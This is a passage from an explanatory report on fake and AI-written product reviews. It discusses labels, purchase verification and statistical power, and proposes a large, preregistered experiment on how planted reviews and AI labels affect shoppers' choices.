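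The "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' experiment suggest that even a visible label can have little effect, and shoppers who look only at the star rating will not see a label on the text. Similarly, FTC staff say that a business may break the law if reviews by insiders materially raise a product's average rating, even if those reviews carry proper disclosures. If a site labeled AI-written reviews but still counted their stars, a planted review would keep much of its influence. The site could exclude those stars from the average, but then ratings from honest customers who used AI would not count either.

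### Checking purchases and warning everyone

Shoppers mostly need to know whether a review reflects a real customer's experience, and a verified purchase is better evidence of that than an AI label. Verification can also help honest customers who use AI, since it reduced the penalty for a ChatGPT byline in Knight and colleagues' second experiment.

Verification also makes it more expensive to plant reviews. AI has made the text almost free, but a review with a purchase badge still requires an order, and sellers usually refund the person who placed it. The seller gets most of the price back as revenue but loses the product and the platform's fee. If those come to £10 for a pair of headphones, 100 badged reviews cost the seller £1,000. This should discourage small sellers more than large ones, and it should discourage sellers more when their products are expensive to make.

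The badge can also make a planted review more convincing if a seller is willing to pay for it. It shows only that someone placed an order, so the reviewer may not have used the product or described it honestly. In the US, the FTC's rule partly addresses this by forbidding businesses to pay for reviews on the condition that they are positive, even if the reviewer bought the product and discloses the payment.

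A general warning does not require anyone to work out which reviews are fake, and it also covers fakes written by people, which an AI label would leave unmarked. In the mock Amazon experiment, a banner about fake reviews steered some people away from the worst product. None of the label studies above provides comparable evidence that AI labels on customer reviews change choices. But each participant in the experiment made only one choice, and shoppers who see the same warning every day may stop reading it.

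## What small studies can miss, and how large a test must be

Many of the experiments on labels and AI text found "no significant difference". Readers can judge how easily such a study could have missed a real effect by working out the smallest effect a study of that size could reliably detect.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

The power of a study is the probability that it will give a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. An estimate usually counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly that large, chance pushes the estimate above the threshold half the time and below it half the time, so the power is 50%. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. Adding 1.96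 and 0.84 gives a simple rule:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that public health researchers normally plan for 80% power, while psychology studies typically have less. If the true effect is only as large as one standard error, the power is 17%.

For two groups of *n* people each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is SD × √(2/*n*). Halving it therefore takes four times as many people. The table applies the rule to some of the experiments on reviews, summaries and chatbots.

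| Experiment | Comparison | Size | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Joachims | Film's rank with GPT or human text | 300 ranks each | 0.32 of a place |
| Restaurant experiment, UMass Boston | Intention to visit after AI or human reviews | About 100 people per group | 0.40 SD |
| Knight and colleagues, first experiment | Persuasiveness of ChatGPT's or the customer's wording | 292 people in all | 0.59 points out of 7 |
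| Salvi and colleagues | Sponsored books chosen with neutral chatbot or search page | About 400 people per group | 9 percentage points |
| Akesson and colleagues | Worst product chosen with or without fake text | About 1,670 people per group | 3.6 percentage points |
| Choi and colleagues | Car purchases with two kinds of summary | About 22,000 users per group | 70 purchases against 107 |

The car-site experiment was by far the largest, but only a few dozen users in each group bought a car. With 70 purchases from one kind of summary, another kind would have had to raise sales by about half for the experiment to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. A field experiment on rare purchases can therefore miss effects that would matter a great deal to a seller.

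The restaurant experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 SD between AI and human reviews. Its before-and-after design may have helped a little. If people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first answers would lower the minimum detectable effect from 0.40 to 0.32 SD. But 0.32 SD is still a large difference to expect between two sets of five-star reviews.

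It is a mistake to calculate a study's power by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one, because the resulting figure only restates the p-value. For the film rankings, the p-value of 0.35 corresponds to a power of about 15%. The minimum detectable effect avoids this problem because it depends on the standard error, not the observed effect. Once the data have been collected, the confidence interval is even more informative.

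### What the film rankings can rule out

On Zhou and Joachims' scale, the five possible ranks are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average squared distance from the midpoint is 0.125, and its square root gives an SD of 0.354. With 300 ranks for each kind of text,

standard error = 0.354 × √(2/300) = 0.029

Films with GPT texts ranked 0.027 higher on this scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.084. In list positions, the interval runs from 0.12 of a place in favor of human texts to 0.33 of a place in favor of GPT texts. The study is fairly good evidence against a large advantage for human texts, but it does not rule out a moderate advantage for GPT texts. If the true shift were less than about a quarter of a place, a study of this size would miss it more than half the time.

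This calculation reproduces the published p-value of 0.35, which suggests that Zhou and Joachims treated all 600 ranks as independent. But ranks within a list are not independent, because when one film moves up, others must move down. If chance lifts a film with a GPT text, it probably pushes down some films with human texts, which widens the gap. If every list mixed two texts of one kind with three of the other, the true standard error would be about a tenth larger, at 0.032. If the mix varied at random from list to list, no correction would be needed on average, because a list with only one kind of text adds nothing to the gap. Zhou and Joachims balanced the texts for each film but do not say how they mixed them within lists.

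The evidence is weaker for the films participants had not seen. The published averages and p-value imply a standard error of about 0.037, so the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is about 0.4 of a place.

First choices matter more than average rank to anyone selling tickets. Films with GPT texts took 63 of the 120 top places, or 52.5%, and the data are compatible with a true share from 44% to 61%. Because the two kinds of text appeared equally often, that range would mean that a film was anywhere from about a quarter less likely to about 60% more likely to come first with a GPT text than with a human one. Detecting a true share of 55% would take about 780 participants.

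### How many people a choice experiment needs

When the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and 7.84 is 2.8 squared. In the mock Amazon experiment, 16.3% of people chose the worst product when only its stars were inflated. The table shows how many people it would take to find a further rise of 6 points, roughly the effect of the fake text, along with some larger and smaller ones.

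| Share choosing the product | Rise | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 16.3% to 28.3% | 12 points | 185 |
| 16.3% to 22.3% | 6 points | 675 |
| 16.3% to 19.3% | 3 points | 2,550 |
| 16.3% to 17.3% | 1 point | 21,900 |

Akesson and colleagues had about 1,670 people per group, more than enough to detect the effect of a full page of fake text. But a single AI-written review among dozens of honest ones might have only a quarter of that effect or less. None of the experiments that compared AI-written reviews with human ones was nearly large enough to detect an effect that small.

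### Testing whether a label changes the effect

Some questions about labels need only two groups. In the invented *Salt Road* experiment, 35% of people chose the film when its AI-written review carried a customer's byline, and 28% did when the byline was AI. A study would need about 690 people per group to detect this 7-point difference 80% of the time. With the example's 500 per group, it would detect the difference only about 67% of the time.

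Testing whether a label changes the difference between two texts' effects takes far more people than testing for the difference itself. Suppose that without labels, 16.3% of shoppers choose a product after reading a neutral review and 22.3% do after reading a promotional one. With AI labels on both reviews, the shares are 16.3% and 19.3%, so the labels have halved the gap from 6 points to 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 3-point change, researchers would need about 5,240 people in each of four groups, or about 21,000 in total. Detecting the original 6-point gap would take only about 1,350 in total.

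The required sample is about sixteen times larger for two reasons. The change in the gap is half as large as the gap, which multiplies the number needed by four. The estimate of that change also contains chance error from four groups instead of two, which doubles the number needed per group, and there are twice as many groups.

Researchers sometimes test the labeled and unlabeled reviews separately to avoid this requirement. Suppose promotional text raises choices by 6 points without a label and by 3 points with one, each with a standard error of 2. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between the two is 3 points with a standard error of 2.8. That difference could easily be chance, so these results don't show that the label weakened the text.

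The same caution applies to Knight and colleagues' crossed experiment. The AI byline made human reviews 1.06 points less persuasive and ChatGPT's versions 0.65 points less. The 0.41-point difference has a standard error of about 0.3, assuming the four groups were about equally precise. The larger penalty on human reviews may therefore be due to chance, at least for persuasiveness.

Experiments with many groups also produce more false alarms. If ten independent comparisons have no real effect behind them, at least one will still be significant 40% of the time. Holtz raised this concern about the seven groups in the car-site experiment and suggested a single model with separate terms for the slant of the summary, the human label, the AI label and their combinations. This would make the results easier to interpret, but the model would have as many terms as there are groups, so it would not make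 the individual comparisons more precise. Researchers could gain precision by comparing all three strengths-only groups with all three balanced ones. This would triple the number of users on each side, but it would show only the average effect of slant across the labels.

### Small studies that do find something

A small study can also mislead when its result is significant. With 100 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.28 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.1 SD, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.8 times the true size. On average, significant estimates would be about 3.4 times the true size, and about 3.5% of them would have the wrong sign.

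Gelman and Carlin call the average overestimate the exaggeration ratio. It is 1.12 at 80% power, but about 1.4 at 50% and 2.5 at 17%. One of their examples is a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Polls moved little during that campaign, so Gelman and Carlin assumed the true difference was no more than about 2 points. If the true difference were 2 points, a study like this would reach significance only 6% of the time. Its significant estimates would be almost ten times too large on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

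The arithmetic is sound, but critics dispute its use. Error Statistics' *Do "underpowered" tests "exaggerate" population effects?* (2022) accepts that an observed effect is exaggerated if there is good evidence that the true effect is smaller, but objects that this conclusion comes from that outside evidence, not from the test's power. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, discusses Gelman's comment that these calculations mainly have rhetorical value and that he would not use them in practice. This surprised Lakens, because the 2014 paper recommends doing them both before and after collecting data.

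As critics rightly point out, an exaggeration ratio is only as reliable as the true effect it assumes. For AI-written reviews, the best outside evidence of that effect comes from one shopping experiment that used fake reviews written by people, so any precise ratio would be misleading. Even so, if journals and newspapers mostly report statistically significant results, the small studies that people hear about will tend to overstate how persuasive AI text is.

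### Seventy people and about 660 answers

The study of AI summaries by Alessa and colleagues found a gap of 32 percentage points (84% against 52%), but it included only 70 people, so that estimate could easily be too large. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* quotes Alessa as saying the researchers did not expect such a large impact.

The uncertainty in the 32-point gap depends on how many answers each person gave and how similar those answers were. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 78, which measures how far the two shares differ relative to chance. If half the answers were about summaries and half about originals, that figure implies about 660 answers, or nine to ten per person. The test treats them as if they came from 660 different people. But someone who likes gadgets may say yes to every product, so their tenth answer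 adds little to the first nine.

If each person reads only summaries or only originals and gives *m* answers with a correlation of *r* between them, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). ScienceBlog's account suggests that different people read the summaries and the originals. The table shows what that would mean for the 32-point gap.

| Similarity of one person's answers | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
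|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (*r* = 0) | 3.4 points | 25 to 39 points |
| Somewhat similar (*r* = 0.2) | 5.6 points | 21 to 43 points |
| Always the same (*r* = 1) | 10.5 points | 11 to 53 points |

The effect remains significant even in the last row, which is unrealistically pessimistic. If each person instead read both summaries and originals, differences between people would partly cancel out, which would probably reduce the uncertainty.

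Chance is therefore unlikely to have inflated the estimate enough to explain most of the gap. If the true effect were 10 points, statistically significant estimates would average about 15 points under the middle assumption, and an estimate of 32 would be almost four standard errors too high. An estimate of 32 would be unsurprising only if people nearly always gave the same answer. The bigger problem is that the chosen summaries were unusual, and a larger sample would measure their effect more precisely without making them typical.

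Alessa and colleagues analyzed willingness to pay with a mixed-effects model, which can account for repeated answers from the same person. They reported a 4.5% increase with a *t* statistic of 4.4, which implies a confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 6.5%. This analysis is more suitable than the chi-squared test, and the estimated effect is much smaller, although willingness to pay is also a different outcome.

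### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A study cannot prove that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that the effect is too small to matter. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains how to do this with two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose the smallest effect of interest. They then use one test to check whether the data rule out a positive effect that large, and the other to do the same for a negative effect. If the data rule out both, the effect is too small to matter by the researchers' own standard.

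This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits entirely between the two limits. For the film rankings, that interval runs from 0.08 of a place in favor of human texts to 0.30 of a place in favor of GPT's. The two kinds of text therefore pass as equivalent if the smallest effect of interest is half a place, but not if it is a quarter of a place. Researchers need to choose the limit before collecting data, because someone who had seen the results could pick whichever limit gave the answer they preferred.

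Researchers can also use the same limit for a stricter test, checking whether an effect is larger than the smallest effect of interest rather than just larger than zero. In the mock Amazon experiment, fake text had an effect of 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 9 points. That whole interval is above a limit of 3 points, so by that standard the effect is large enough to matter as well as statistically significant.

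#### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

The limit should depend on the costs and benefits of the decision. Suppose a seller spends £1,000 on 100 planted reviews, 10,000 shoppers see the product page, and each extra sale earns £20. The seller breaks even with 50 extra sales, which raises the share of shoppers who buy by half a percentage point. If 16.3% would have bought the product without the planted reviews, detecting that increase would take about 87,000 people per group. Only a large platform could run such an experiment, so a null result from an ordinary online study cannot show that planted reviews are unprofitable.

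A regulator might choose a higher limit because it cares about harm to shoppers and has limited resources. Three percentage points would be defensible, since that is about half the effect Akesson and colleagues found for a full page of fake text. If 23% of people choose a product whether a human or an AI wrote the review, showing that the two kinds of review are equivalent to within 3 points would take about 3,400 people per group.

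### A design that could answer the question

An experiment large enough for that limit could also separate the effects of planting a review, AI wording, slant and labels. Each participant would choose one of five equally priced products or films, including the target, from a page showing honest reviews of all five. The researchers would randomly assign participants to seven groups. One group would see only the honest reviews. The other six would also see a planted review of the target, written by a person, by a model asked for a neutral review, or by a model asked to promote the item. Each kind of planted review would be shown to two groups, one with a label crediting AI and one without.

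| Groups compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No extra review and each unlabeled review | Effect of adding a review |
| Human and neutral AI, both unlabeled | Effect of the model's wording |
| Neutral AI and promotional AI, both unlabeled | Effect of promotion |
| Same text with and without the label | Effect of disclosure |

The human writers and the model asked for a neutral review should get the same facts, instructions and length limit. Otherwise, the model may seem more persuasive only because it had more information, as GPT did in the film experiment. Every group should see the same star rating, so that only the text varies. To test whether a model promotes an item better than a paid person does, the design would need another pair of groups with promotional reviews by people.

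Researchers also need to choose the honest reviews carefully. Akesson and colleagues treated a review as genuine if its verdict matched the product's test results from Which?, but acknowledged that they could never be certain it was. Using reviews from before ChatGPT's release would reduce the risk that AI wrote some of them.

#### Many items and many texts

An experiment with one review of each kind measures how persuasive those particular reviews are. If the effects of individual texts have an SD of 4 percentage points, and each kind of review has only five examples, the choice of texts alone adds a standard error of 2.5 points to the comparison. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce this error, but using 40 independent texts of each kind reduces it to 0.9 points. The experiment should therefore include dozens of target items, each with its own human, neutral and promotional reviews. Using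 the same items for every kind of review also prevents a popular item from favoring one kind. The analysis has to allow for differences between items, as Holtz suggested when asking whether the car-site researchers should have accounted for repeated views of the same car.

#### Number of people

If 20% of people choose the target without an extra review, detecting a rise to 23% takes about 2,940 people per group. The equivalence test takes about 3,400 per group. Seven groups of 3,500, or 24,500 people in total, would leave a small margin for both. Paying each participant £2, as Akesson and colleagues did, would cost £49,000, not counting the prizes. Even an experiment this large would reliably detect a label's effect on the gap between two texts only if the label changed that gap by about 4 percentage points or more.

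The test would need fewer people if each person made four choices, one in each of four product categories. If the correlation between one person's choices were 0.1, four choices would give about as much information as three from different people, and 8,000 participants would be enough. But people who see four similar pages are more likely to guess the study's purpose. Each person should see the same kind of review on all four pages, because a label on one page could make them suspicious of the next.

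These formulas are only a starting point, because they don't allow for differences between texts. Simulation gives a better estimate. Researchers generate thousands of artificial datasets with a known effect, run the planned analysis on each, and count how often the conclusion is correct. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes a version based on confidence intervals that works for both equivalence tests and tests against a minimum effect.

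#### Choices, awareness and the analysis plan

As in the mock Amazon experiment, a lottery should give some participants the product they picked. Researchers should confirm beforehand that they can deliver the prizes. If each participant makes four choices, researchers can draw one of a winner's choices at random as the prize, which gives people a reason to take all four seriously.

Questions about who wrote the reviews should wait until after the last choice, and people who suspected AI should stay in the main analysis.

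Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should publish the smallest effect of interest, the rules for excluding participants and the order of the main tests. They could test first whether the unlabeled promotional AI review beats no review, then whether it beats the neutral AI review, then whether neutral AI and human reviews are equivalent, and then whether the label weakens the promotional review's effect. If they stop at the first test that fails and treat later results as exploratory, the overall risk of a false positive stays at 5% without more participants.

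#### Debriefing

This experiment would mislead people, so participants need an explanation afterwards. Akesson and colleagues never told participants that the reviews were real, and they explained the experiment's purpose to everyone at the end. They also argued that nobody lost money, because the fake reviews could affect only which free product a winner received.

The proposed design would go further by putting a false AI label on human-written reviews. Leaving out that group would avoid the false statement and require 3,500 fewer participants, but then the researchers could not tell whether a label hurts human text more than AI text. If they keep the group, the debriefing should reveal which reviews were planted, who wrote them and which labels were false. Lottery winners should then be able to switch to a different product before anything ships. Offering everyone that choice before the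 draw would also show how many people change their minds after the debriefing.
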